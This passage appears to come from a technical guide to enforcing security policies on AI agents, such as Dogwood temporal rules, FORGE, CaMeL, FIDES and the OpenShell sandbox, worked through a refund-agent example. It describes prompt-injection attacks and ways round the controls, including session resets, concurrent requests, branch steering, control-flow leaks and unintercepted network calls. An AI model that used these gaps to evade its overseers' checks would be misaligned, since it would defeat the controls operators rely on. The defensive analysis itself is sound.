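Dogwood instead keeps the calculation in the policy. It first needs to know which actions exist and what data each one involves, and it generates this schema from the list of tools that an MCP server publishes. As AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes, the list supplies the tools' names, arguments and return values. The refund tool's entry might look like this (an illustration):

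```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "amount"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "status": { "type": "string" } }
  }
}
```

The tool becomes one action, which can produce three kinds of event. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines them as follows, here with the refund tool's fields:

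| Event | When the gateway records it | Fields from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | It authorizes a call | `input.customer_id`, `input.amount` |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | The same, plus `output.status` |
| `error` | It refuses the call, or the tool fails | `input.customer_id`, `input.amount` |

Each event also includes the principal, the gateway, a request number and a session identifier. The model doesn't write any of these events. It can choose the arguments of a call, but it can't add a false approval to the history by writing in a message that a supervisor agreed.

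Generating the schema saves work, but a second refund tool would still be a separate action with its own fields, which is the problem Fatmi's standard record addresses.

### Rules about the past

A temporal condition goes in a clause that begins `when temporal`, while ordinary Cedar conditions stay in `when`. InfoQ lists four operators in the open-source language:

| Operator | What it computes over a period | Example for the refund agent |
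|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | Whether an event occurred | Did the agent look up this customer in the past hour? |
| `count_within` | How many times it occurred | How many refunds did the agent make today? |
| `count_distinct_within` | How many different values occurred | How many different customers received one? |
| `sum_within` | A running total | How much money did the agent pay out? |

All four are shorthand for longer expressions in *metric first-order temporal logic*, a formal logic for statements about what happened and when. AWS's documentation for the gateway writes sums out in the longer form. In that syntax, rule B might look like this (an illustration):

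```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___issue_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<arn>"
)
when temporal {
    exists (paid: Long).
        (sum refund for (refund: Long), (p: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 24h (
                AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___issue_refund"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.amount: refund
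                } && tp(p)))) == paid
        && paid > 500
};
```

The `formerly` clause selects the refund requests from the past 24 hours and takes the amount from each. `tp(p)` attaches each amount to its own point in time, so two refunds of $200 are counted separately. `sum` adds the amounts, and the rule forbids the call if the total is above $500.

The total includes the call under review. If the agent has already refunded 200 dollars twice, a third refund of 200 would bring the total to 600, so the gateway refuses it. A third refund of only 100 would bring the total to exactly 500 and goes through. A refund that the gateway authorizes but the payment provider rejects still counts. *Agenra* uses the same cautious rule. The 24 hours run back from the current request, so the total doesn't reset at midnight.

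Cedar still makes the final decision. Before it does, Dogwood translates the temporal condition into a field of the request's context and works out the field's value from the event history. In effect, Cedar receives a much simpler rule (an illustration with an invented field name):

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.over_daily_limit };
```

This resembles the Rego policy for Microsoft's toolkit, which reads a total called `refunded_24h`. But Dogwood calculates the value from a rule that a reviewer can read, and the company doesn't have to write separate code for each limit.

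### Three transfers at once

The word `request` in rule B matters more than it seems to. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which an agent may transfer up to 5,000 dollars in total and sends three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same time. None of them finishes before the gateway has checked all three. The gateway would calculate these totals, depending on which events the rule adds up:

| Transfer | Total of `response` events | Total of `request` events |
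|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2,000 |
| Second | 0 | 4,000 |
| Third | 0 | 6,000 |

A rule that adds up responses counts only completed transfers. None has completed yet, so all three go through and the agent moves 6,000 dollars. A rule that adds up requests differs by only one word, but it also counts transfers in progress, so it refuses the third. If the transfers came one after another, the rule that adds up responses would still allow the third, because its total excludes the call under review and would be only 4,000 dollars, but it would refuse a fourth. When the calls are simultaneous, this rule can allow any number of transfers before the first one completes.

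AWS's gateway handles only one authorization at a time in each session, as AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains. Two simultaneous requests therefore can't both pass by being checked against the same outdated total. But a rule that counts responses can still fail, because the gateway can authorize a second transfer before the bank has responded to the first.

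Approvals are more difficult. AWS gives a rule that is meant to limit each approval to one transfer. It permits a transfer if an approval occurred within the past hour and no transfer has completed since. The rule has to check for a completed transfer because otherwise the current request would count as having used the approval. But if a second transfer is requested while the first is in progress, the condition still holds, so one approval would cover both. AWS advises waiting for each response before sending a call that depends on it. The rule doesn't enforce this, so the one-transfer limit depends on the agent harness following the advice.

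### What the history costs

The first drawback is the work of maintaining the event log. According to InfoQ's summary of the warnings in Dogwood's repository, someone must ensure that timestamps are correct, events are genuine, names stay consistent and one customer organization's history never reaches another. The log also needs durable storage and a limit on how long it keeps sensitive data. If an attacker could delete two refunds from the log, rule B would permit two more.

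Evaluation can also take longer as the log grows, because the total depends on more events. AWS's gateway limits this by deleting events older than 24 hours. This keeps events exactly long enough for rule B, but not for a weekly refund limit.

The greatest loss is formal analysis. Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of adding temporal conditions to Cedar. A company can keep some of the benefit by writing every temporal rule as a `forbid` rule, which can only remove permissions. If an analysis of the ordinary Cedar rules proves that no refund above 200 dollars can pass, adding rule B can't make that false. The analysis still won't detect a mistake in rule B.

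Such mistakes are easy to make, and AWS's own tutorial, *Securing AI agents*, contains two. One rule is meant to stop a banking agent from trading if there has been no contact with a human adviser in the past 15 minutes. It does the reverse, permitting trades only when there has been no such contact. Another rule is meant to limit the total value of trades to 60,000 dollars, but it adds up a field from requests for market prices. Testing each rule on a few sequences of calls would reveal both errors. The gateway also has a log-only mode, in which a company can see which calls a new rule would allow or block before enforcing it.

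### Limits that end with the session

A caller can reset a count used by a temporal policy by starting a new session, because the history belongs to one session and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS acknowledges in its documentation that this is possible, and advises against using such a limit as a security control against a determined caller. AWS's tutorial states that temporal policies can't be bypassed, whatever the agent does, but this is true only in the narrow sense that code in the agent can't change the rules or the history at the gateway.

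This is a serious gap for the refund agent. If the harness starts a new session for each customer, rule B's limit applies only within each conversation, as it did with AgentSpec's record of a single run.

The company could instead put all refunds in one session. The session identifier would have to come from code that the agent can't alter, such as a small proxy in front of the gateway. Every refund would also have to use the same user identity, because the gateway keeps a separate history for each user even if two users send the same identifier. AWS recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible because the gateway authorizes one call at a time per session. A small support desk could probably accept the resulting delay, while a large retailer might need a shared total in its own payment system.

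A session may not last a full day, because the gateway ends active sessions when someone adds or changes a temporal rule, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The next sessions start with an empty history, so after an edit at noon the agent could pay out another 500 dollars. The service also allows at most 25 temporal policies per policy engine and three temporal operators per policy.

### The interpreter, the local engine and the service

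AWS released Dogwood's language and a reference interpreter under the Apache 2.0 licence. The interpreter is for exploring and testing the language, and AWS says it is not for authorization in production. It lacks the trusted log that real payments would require. AWS is not accepting outside contributions yet.

The gateway is the managed version. It records the events and evaluates the rules, so a company doesn't have to build a log. However, the company must send its tool calls through AWS and pay for each authorization.

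A third option, the Dogwood Local Engine, came after the August release. AWS introduced it on its open-source blog before announcing Strands Box, a sandbox that also uses Dogwood (covered in a later section). The warning about production use applies to the August interpreter, so it doesn't establish whether the Local Engine is suitable for production.

### Customer records in Dogwood

Dogwood can express the crude version of rule C with `formerly`: forbid outside email if `get_customer` has returned a record in this session. A more useful rule restricts where email can go (an illustration):

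```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___send_email",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<arn>"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h
        AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___get_customer"::response{
            eventResource: resource,
            output.email: context.input.to
        }
};
```

The rule permits an email only if its address matches one that `get_customer` returned in the past hour. An injected instruction to send a record to an unknown address would fail. This improves on the stateless gates, which have no access to the tool's earlier result.

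This still isn't rule C, because it checks where the address came from but not the text of the message. The agent can email a customer anything from the record, and if it looked up two customers in one session, it can send the first one's phone number to the second. An attacker who is also a customer could have the agent look up the attacker's own record first.

### FORGE: what influenced the call

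A Dogwood rule can establish that one event came before another, but not that the first influenced the second. FORGE, a research system from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and partners, tracks possible influence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes its *event graph*, in which each message, tool call and tool result is a point. An arrow leads from each event to every later event that may depend on it directly.

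Companies write FORGE's rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. In the paper's simplified notation, rule C might look like this (an illustration):

```
FromRecord(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
FromRecord(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), FromRecord(f).
Deny(a)       :- ExternalSend(a), FromRecord(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The first line marks every customer record. The second marks any event `e` that depends on a marked event `f`. The third blocks any marked email to an outside address.

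The second line is *recursive*, because it defines `FromRecord` in terms of itself. Suppose one agent reads a customer's record and summarizes it, and a second agent uses the summary to write an email. FORGE marks the record, then the summary, then the request to send the email, which it refuses. The same line works for a chain of any length, across any number of agents.

When an agent proposes an action, FORGE pauses the action until the graph includes everything that came before it. FORGE then works out what follows from the rules. A `Deny` overrides an `Allow`, and if the rules produce neither, FORGE applies a default that the company chooses.

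In the graph, FORGE treats a model's output as dependent on every message in its input, because nobody can tell which parts the model used. Once a customer's record is in the conversation, every later email from that agent has the mark, including "your refund is on its way". With a single refund agent, the rule is therefore no better than Dogwood's crude version. It is better when several agents work together, because an agent that never received the record, directly or through another agent, can still write to customers.

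FORGE can enforce rule A with a comparison in one `Deny` rule. Rule B is awkward to write because FORGE's Datalog rules have no built-in notion of time, so the rule's author would have to manage timestamps by hand. Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding temporal operators in future work, based on the logic that Dogwood uses.

### How FORGE performed

The most relevant test for the refund agent is τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Palumbo and colleagues translated its airline and retail policies into Datalog and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents also had the written policy in their prompts. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks.

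Refusing calls can help an agent finish its work because the refusal includes feedback, which lets the agent correct a mistake and try again. Most of the gain came from tasks where FORGE blocked a call. Airline scores on those tasks rose by 31.1 percentage points. But Gemini's overall airline score fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. The team wrote rules that fit these two domains well, so the results don't show what a company would get from a first draft.

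Another test used a drug-safety system with five agents. They were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before searching a US government database of drug labels. In 15 trials, they made 40 unauthorized searches without FORGE and none with it. All 15 final answers were correct in both conditions. The rule checked that the approval was among the events that led to the search and belonged to the same agent session, so an approval from an earlier session did not count.

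On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent, the protection was stronger but the cost was high. The agent was again GPT-4o, and in the results below it received a reminder of the user's request after each set of tool results:

| Defence added to the reminder | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
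| A model picks the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with an information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The information-flow policy, which comes from FIDES (covered in the next section), blocks important actions once untrusted text is in the agent's context. This stops attacks but also most of the legitimate work. The provenance policy instead checks whether the user asked for the action and where its arguments came from. With this policy, the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks with about the same security. The simple tool filter stopped most of the attacks and let the agent complete more tasks than either policy did. The extra protection is worthwhile only where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

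With 32 agents running, half of FORGE's checks took less than 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. Retries after refusals add more time than the checks do. On AgentDojo, the average run took 7.70 seconds with the provenance policy, compared with 5.93 without it.

The formal guarantee depends on FORGE intercepting every action the policy covers and on its graph containing every relevant dependency. FORGE intercepts actions by modifying the functions that run tools in LangChain and other frameworks, along with two common Python libraries for web requests. Code that opens a network connection in another way escapes the check, as it would with AEGIS.

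Palumbo and colleagues provide public GitHub repositories for FORGE and for the evaluation. FORGE is a research system, and a company should check its licence before building on it.

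## CaMeL and FIDES: rules about where data came from

With a single refund agent, FORGE blocks every outside email once a customer's record is in the conversation. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, reduce this problem by keeping text like that record away from the model that chooses the tool calls. The model can still pass the text from one tool to another without reading it, while ordinary code tracks where each piece came from, which makes the precise version of rule C possible.

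### A planner and a reader

Both systems build on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and explains again in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). One model, the *planner*, takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. A separate model, the *reader*, has no tools and handles untrusted text such as emails. The reader's answer goes into a variable, which the planner refers to by name without seeing its contents. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore influence the reader but can't make it call a tool.

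The CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, points out a gap in this separation. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and the reader has to extract Bob's address from some meeting notes. If an attacker has edited the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the wrong person, even though the planner's steps are what the user wanted.

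CaMeL closes the gap with a program and an interpreter. The planner writes its whole plan in a restricted version of Python before any tool runs. The interpreter then runs the plan line by line and tags each value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against the rule for that tool. In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

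### The refund agent in CaMeL

Suppose a support employee asks the agent to handle a complaint from customer C-1042. The planner receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the complaint. It might write this program (an illustration):

```python
record = get_customer("C-1042")
amount = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"How much does this customer want back? {complaint}",
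    output_schema=int,
)
issue_refund(customer_id="C-1042", amount=amount)
send_email(to=record.email, body="Your refund is on its way.")
```

The function `query_quarantined_llm` runs the reader. If the complaint contains an instruction to email the customer database to an attacker, the reader may try to follow it, but it can only return a whole number, and no line of the program sends the database anywhere.

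The company's rule for `send_email` compares the recipient with the people who may read the body. The sentence about the refund came from the plan itself, so anyone may read it and the email goes out. Now suppose the planner had tried to write a more helpful message (an illustration):

```python
summary = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Summarize this customer's file for a reply: {record}",
    output_schema=str,
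)
send_email(to=record.email, body=summary)
```

The company has marked the contents of `record` as readable by support staff only. The interpreter gives `summary` the same tag because the reader wrote it from the record. The customer isn't support staff, so the interpreter blocks the call and rule C holds. The tag also covers paraphrases, which a text search in AgentSpec would miss. But the interpreter would also block a summary that contained nothing private, because it tracks where text came from and not what it means.

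Tags don't help with rules A and B, but a checker can examine a plan in advance if it is written as a program. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system called CaMeLoT that checks an agent's whole plan against rules about sequences before the plan runs. This still wouldn't enforce rule B, because one plan doesn't include the refunds that other plans paid that morning.

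CaMeL also trusts the user's request. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, count this among its weaknesses and propose screening the request first. For the refund agent, it is safer to have an employee or a fixed program make the request and to let the customer's words enter only as data. If customers typed their requests straight to the planner, an attacker could ask for a harmful plan.

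### How FIDES combines labels

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. It gives every piece of data an information-flow label with two parts (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The integrity part marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part lists the people who may read the data.

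When the agent produces something from two sources, the result gets a label that combines theirs:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here i₁ and i₂ are the integrity labels, and R₁ and R₂ are the sets of readers. The operator ⊔ combines two labels. The result is untrusted if either source is, and only people who may read both sources may read it.

Suppose Ana, a customer, writes a complaint to Sam in customer support. The complaint is untrusted, and Ana and Sam may read it. The company's record on Ana is trusted, and only Sam and his manager, Lee, may read it. If the agent drafts a reply from both, the calculation is:

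(U, {Ana, Sam}) ⊔ (T, {Sam, Lee}) = (U, {Sam})

Ana isn't among the permitted readers, so a rule that checks recipients stops the agent from sending her the draft. The draft is also untrusted, because her complaint might contain an injected instruction.

### What FIDES hides and what it refuses

If every tool result went into the conversation, the conversation would soon have the most restrictive label and the agent could do very little. FIDES therefore checks each field of a result before the model receives it. If the field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. If the company's labels require FIDES to hide two of the record's fields, the model might receive this (an illustration):

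```json
{
  "customer_id": "C-1042",
  "email": "#get_customer-result-0.email#",
  "notes": "#get_customer-result-0.notes#"
}
```

The model can put the first variable in the `to` field of an email, and FIDES fills in the real address when it makes the call. If the model needs information from the notes, it can ask a reader without tools, whose answer goes into another variable. The model can also inspect a variable directly, but this adds both the text and its label to the conversation, so inspecting an untrusted complaint makes the whole conversation untrusted.

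FIDES refuses calls that break either of two rules. The first requires important actions, such as payments, to come from a trusted conversation, so the agent could no longer call `issue_refund` after inspecting the complaint. The second permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues allowed an email if it satisfied either rule, so an agent in a trusted conversation could email private data to anyone. They reason that an attacker can't have caused such an email, so the user probably wanted it. However, the model could still choose the wrong recipient by mistake. Rule C has no exception for trusted conversations, so the refund agent needs the rule about recipients to be enforced even there.

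### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21. The rest still succeeded because the model sometimes inspected a variable that contained an attack. Adding the rules reduced the number to zero. These counts are slightly lower than those from AgentDojo's automatic scoring because the team checked the successes by hand and removed those that weren't real.

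This result shows only that the checks work when the labels are right. The team marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used that field. A company can't know in advance where attackers will plant their text, so its own labels may miss some of the fields they use.

The rules also made the agent less useful. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

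| Tasks | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o with FIDES | o1, no defence | o1 with FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

The stronger model, o1, was better at working with variables but still failed many banking and Slack tasks. In over 40% of banking and Slack tasks, the next step depends on the content of the data, compared with at most 10% of office and travel tasks. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. This is the intended behavior, because FIDES can't distinguish a real bill from an attacker's.

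Hiding text lets the agent complete more tasks under the same rules. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an agent with the same rules but no hidden variables, and with o1 it completed 16 points more.

In February 2026, some of the same researchers returned to FIDES in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). They argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair because an undefended agent completes more tasks only by acting without permission, whereas many real products ask a person before each important action. They therefore counted the tasks an agent could finish without any approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action finished 24.3% of tasks without approval, and FIDES finished 50.1%. FIDES also reduced the total number of approvals across all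 completed tasks from 48.2 to 18.8, averaged over five runs.

A new version, Prudentia, which gives the planner the labels and rules, finished 59.1% of tasks without approval. No real people took part in these tests, so Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every blocked call in a task that the agent went on to complete.

### Later tests of CaMeL

The CaMeL paper claims that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support this for security but much less for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran the published code on the full benchmark in June, using adapters to connect the two:

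| | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 629 | At least 20 | 0 |
| Tasks completed under attack, out of 629 | 337 | 195 |
| Tasks completed with no attack, out of 97 | 59 | 29 |

That test was designed to compare both systems with a new competing system, and the adapters may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports a large loss on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Switching on CaMeL's rules halved the number of tasks it completed, so most of that loss came from the rules and not from writing the plan as a program.

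CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles a tool's result before the result exists, so it can't look at the result to work out its structure, as an ordinary agent can. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the planner needs a description of what each tool returns. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack this, so testers have to add it. For the refund agent, the company would have to document the fields of a customer record, which is a small, one-time job.

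CaMeL also uses more text than an agent with no defence. In October 2025, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured the difference with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output. Costa and colleagues give no such figure for FIDES, but acknowledge that calls to the reader add delay and cost, and that they hadn't tried to make the system efficient.

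A separate planner may not be necessary for this level of protection. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a programming language's type system to control where data can go and keeps a single agent loop. On the same models, it completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. AgentDojo counted one attack as successful, but only because the agent, which booked the right hotel, had quoted reviews in which the attacker recommended a different one.

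### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

A CaMeL program can contain conditions and loops, but the planner has to write every branch before the program reads the data. If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, the planner can't write the steps, because they are in the email. CaMeL doesn't support such tasks. Progent allows them by expanding the agent's permissions, which carries some risk.

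As a compromise, FIDES lets the planner ask the reader a question that permits only a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, and then inspect the answer. A company's policy can treat such an answer as safe, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a single yes or no. The refund agent could ask whether the complaint describes a broken product, and pay only if the answer is yes. This protection is limited, since a false yes is still enough to get a dishonest customer a refund. Costa and colleagues left fixed-answer questions out of their main tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

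Prudentia can also ask a person to *endorse* a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. Instead of approving ten separate actions, the person can read the email and endorse it once, and the agent does the rest. But if the person overlooks an injected eleventh task, FIDES will treat that one as trusted too.

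### Harm without a change of plan

An attacker can also do damage while the agent follows the right plan. In the CaMeL program above, the refund amount comes from the complaint. A customer who paid 20 dollars for a kettle could write that it cost 190, and the reader would return 190. The agent would then take the steps the employee intended, looking up the record, paying the refund and sending the email, but it would refund 190 dollars.

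The solution is a rule about the argument. If `issue_refund` accepts only amounts from a trusted source, the planner has to take the price from the company's order records. CaMeL's tags make such a rule possible, as does the strict form of the FIDES rule for important actions, which requires trusted arguments as well as a trusted conversation. But the version that Costa and colleagues tested checked only the conversation, so a payment to an account number from an untrusted email could have passed.

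*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related attack called *branch steering*. A plan might be to pay a refund if the product is broken and otherwise to refuse. The attacker changes the data so that the program takes the branch that pays the refund, without adding a step to the plan. This is especially hard to prevent when an agent works by clicking on a screen, because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to. The refund agent is easier to protect because the name `issue_refund` makes the effect clear.

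### Leaks that the labels miss

Labels can miss information that leaks through a program's decisions. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL. The following program reveals whether a customer owes money (an illustration based on their example):

```python
owes_money = True
paid_up = True
if record.debt > 0:
    paid_up = False
if paid_up:
    owes_money = False
if owes_money:
    send_email(to="outside@example.com", body="Hello")
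```

Suppose the customer is in debt. The first condition holds, so the program changes `paid_up`, and CaMeL marks that variable as private. The program then skips the second condition. CaMeL marks a variable only when the program changes it, so `owes_money` stays public even though its value now depends on the debt. The program therefore sends the email. Because it does so only when the customer owes money, the recipient can infer the debt from the email's arrival.

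Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL runs its interpreter in a loop that retries after a failure. Whether a rule blocks an attempt can depend on private data, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms formally that tags that track data but not the program's decisions don't protect every plan.

For the refund agent, the practical risk is small. CaMeL's planner never reads the complaint, so an attacker can't easily get it to write a program like this one. FIDES deliberately doesn't try to prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues explain that doing so would in effect mean banning all public actions after the agent has used private data, which would bring back the crude version of rule C.

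Garby and colleagues designed an alternative with a stronger guarantee, a small programming language for agents. A computer-checked proof shows that the language's labels also cover a program's decisions. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL running without its rules, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

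### From research code to Microsoft's framework

CaMeL's code is public but meant for reproducing the paper's experiments. According to SourcePulse's summary of the repository, *camel-prompt-injection by google-research*, Google plans no maintenance and doesn't expect to fix bugs. The repository's introduction doesn't name a licence, so a company should check the terms before reusing the code. According to Ecosyste.ms, the original FIDES repository is a tutorial notebook with an MIT licence and no software releases.

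Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the Microsoft Agent Framework, a maintained toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES from version 1.3.0. Microsoft still marks the feature as experimental, and it works only in Python. Some GitHub tools also have experimental support, according to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 deployed agent systems in April and found none that used such labels.

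In the Agent Framework, a developer states what each tool may receive. The refund agent's email tool might begin like this (an illustration):

```python
@tool(additional_properties={"max_allowed_confidentiality": "public"})
async def send_email(to: str, body: str) -> dict: ...
```

If `get_customer` labels its results as private, the framework refuses to send email once a record is in the conversation, which is again the crude version of rule C. By default the framework hides untrusted results from the model, but not private ones. To get the more precise rule, the developer could return the record in separate parts, with the email address labeled public and the notes labeled both private and untrusted, so that the framework hides the notes. The framework has only three levels of confidentiality, so it can't express a list of readers like Sam and Lee.

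The most serious risk is a missing label. According to the announcement, the framework treats unlabelled tool results as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default, untrusted and public. Under either default, if a developer forgets to label `get_customer`, the framework treats every customer record as public, and the confidentiality check lets the records out without any error. A company that relies on rule C should change the default to private in the framework's settings before adding any tools.

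## NVIDIA OpenShell and AWS Strands Box: policies enforced by a sandbox

CaMeL and FIDES can track data only while it passes through their own code. If an agent can run a script, the script can open files and network connections that have no labels. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs the whole agent in a sandbox, where the operating system and a network proxy check what every program does, whichever tool started it. Strands Box, from AWS, and a script runner called Rex instead give the agent a smaller language in which each operation can be checked against the rules.

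### Files, processes and the network

OpenShell runs each agent in its own container, which separates the agent's programs from the rest of the machine. The policy is a single YAML file, and NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* describes its parts.

The file section lists the folders that the agent may read and those it may also change. The agent can't access any other folders. OpenShell enforces the list with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts which files a program and its child processes can open. The limits therefore also cover scripts such as `close_day.py`, as they do in Codex's sandbox.

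The process section sets the user account that the agent runs under. OpenShell rejects any policy that specifies root, the account with full control of a Linux system. It also blocks dangerous system calls (a program's requests to the kernel).

The network section allows a connection only if an entry lists both the address and the program, so a company can let `npm` reach a package registry without letting `curl` do the same.

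An administrator can change the network rules while the agent is working, but must create a new sandbox to change the file or process rules.

By default, if the kernel doesn't support Landlock, OpenShell logs a warning and starts the agent without it. NVIDIA considers this default appropriate for most deployments, partly because a harmless missing folder would otherwise stop the sandbox from starting. A company that relies on the file rules should choose the stricter setting, `hard_requirement`, which prevents the sandbox from starting if any listed path is unavailable.

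### One request through the proxy

All network traffic from the sandbox goes through a proxy. In a demonstration from NVIDIA, a developer uses `curl`, a program that sends web requests, to contact GitHub from a new sandbox. No entry permits the connection, so the proxy refuses it. The developer then leaves the sandbox and applies a policy that gives read-only access to GitHub. A request to read a page now succeeds, but a request to create an issue titled "oops" does not. The proxy handles that last request in four steps:

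1. `curl` asks the proxy to connect to `api.github.com` on port 443.
2. The proxy finds an entry that lists both this address and `curl`, so it accepts the connection.
3. The entry contains `protocol: rest`, which tells the proxy to decrypt the traffic and read the HTTP request. The request is a `POST` to `/repos/octocat/hello-world/issues`.
4. Read-only access permits the methods `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`. The proxy therefore refuses the `POST` and returns an error that names the method and path.

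The sandbox checks the program for every connection, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces per-binary network restrictions* (2026). But it identifies the program file, not the code that the program runs, so an entry for `/usr/bin/node` covers every JavaScript file that the agent writes and runs with Node.

Some settings switch off the later steps. If an entry omits `protocol: rest`, the proxy checks only the program, host and port, and passes on the encrypted traffic unread. In `audit` mode, it logs forbidden requests but lets them through. A program that proves its identity with its own certificate may need to be exempted from decryption, in which case the proxy can't check its requests either.

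### From YAML to Cedar

NVIDIA is moving OpenShell's policies to Cedar, the AWS language that evaluates one request at a time. Suppose the refund agent may use `curl` to look up orders on a company server. In the YAML format, the rule might look like this (an illustration):

```yaml
network_policies:
  orders:
    endpoints:
      - host: orders.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
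        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: /orders/*
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

The same rule in ordinary Cedar might look like this (an illustration with invented names for the program, action and host, which OpenShell may represent differently):

```
permit (
    principal == Program::"/usr/bin/curl",
    action == Action::"GET",
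    resource == Host::"orders.example.com:443"
)
when {
    context.path like "/orders/*" &&
    !(context.path like "/orders/*/*")
};
```

The Cedar version needs a second pattern because Cedar's asterisk also matches slashes. In path patterns like the YAML one, a single asterisk normally stops at the next slash, so the rule covers `/orders/1042` but not `/orders/1042/customer`. If someone copied that pattern into Cedar unchanged, the agent could also read customer details.

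Raman gives two reasons for choosing Cedar besides its decidable comparisons: it is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to temporal policies. The second reason makes sense because, according to AWS, Dogwood supports all existing Cedar policies. A company could therefore keep its Cedar rules and add rules about earlier events when it needs them.

The change is still in progress. NVIDIA's overview of the current 0.1 series describes YAML policies, and Raman's post of 9 November lists a prover and temporal policies as still to come.

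### Checking a request for more access

The policy will sometimes block something a long-running agent needs, and someone then has to decide whether to change the network rules. A person who reviews every such request may stop reading carefully, as with Codex's approval prompts. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) proposes using mathematical proof to reason about these changes.

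A *prover* can search for a request that the new network rules allow but the old ones refused, as Progent's solver does for tool calls. For OpenShell's HTTP rules, a request consists of a program, host, port, method and path.

Suppose the agent proposes replacing `/orders/*` in the YAML rule with `/orders/1042`. The prover finds no newly permitted request, so the change is safe to accept without review. If the agent instead proposes `/orders/**`, the prover might return this example:

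```
/usr/bin/curl   GET   orders.example.com:443   /orders/1042/customer
```

The two patterns differ by one asterisk, which a reviewer could easily miss. The example makes it obvious that the agent would gain access to customer details.

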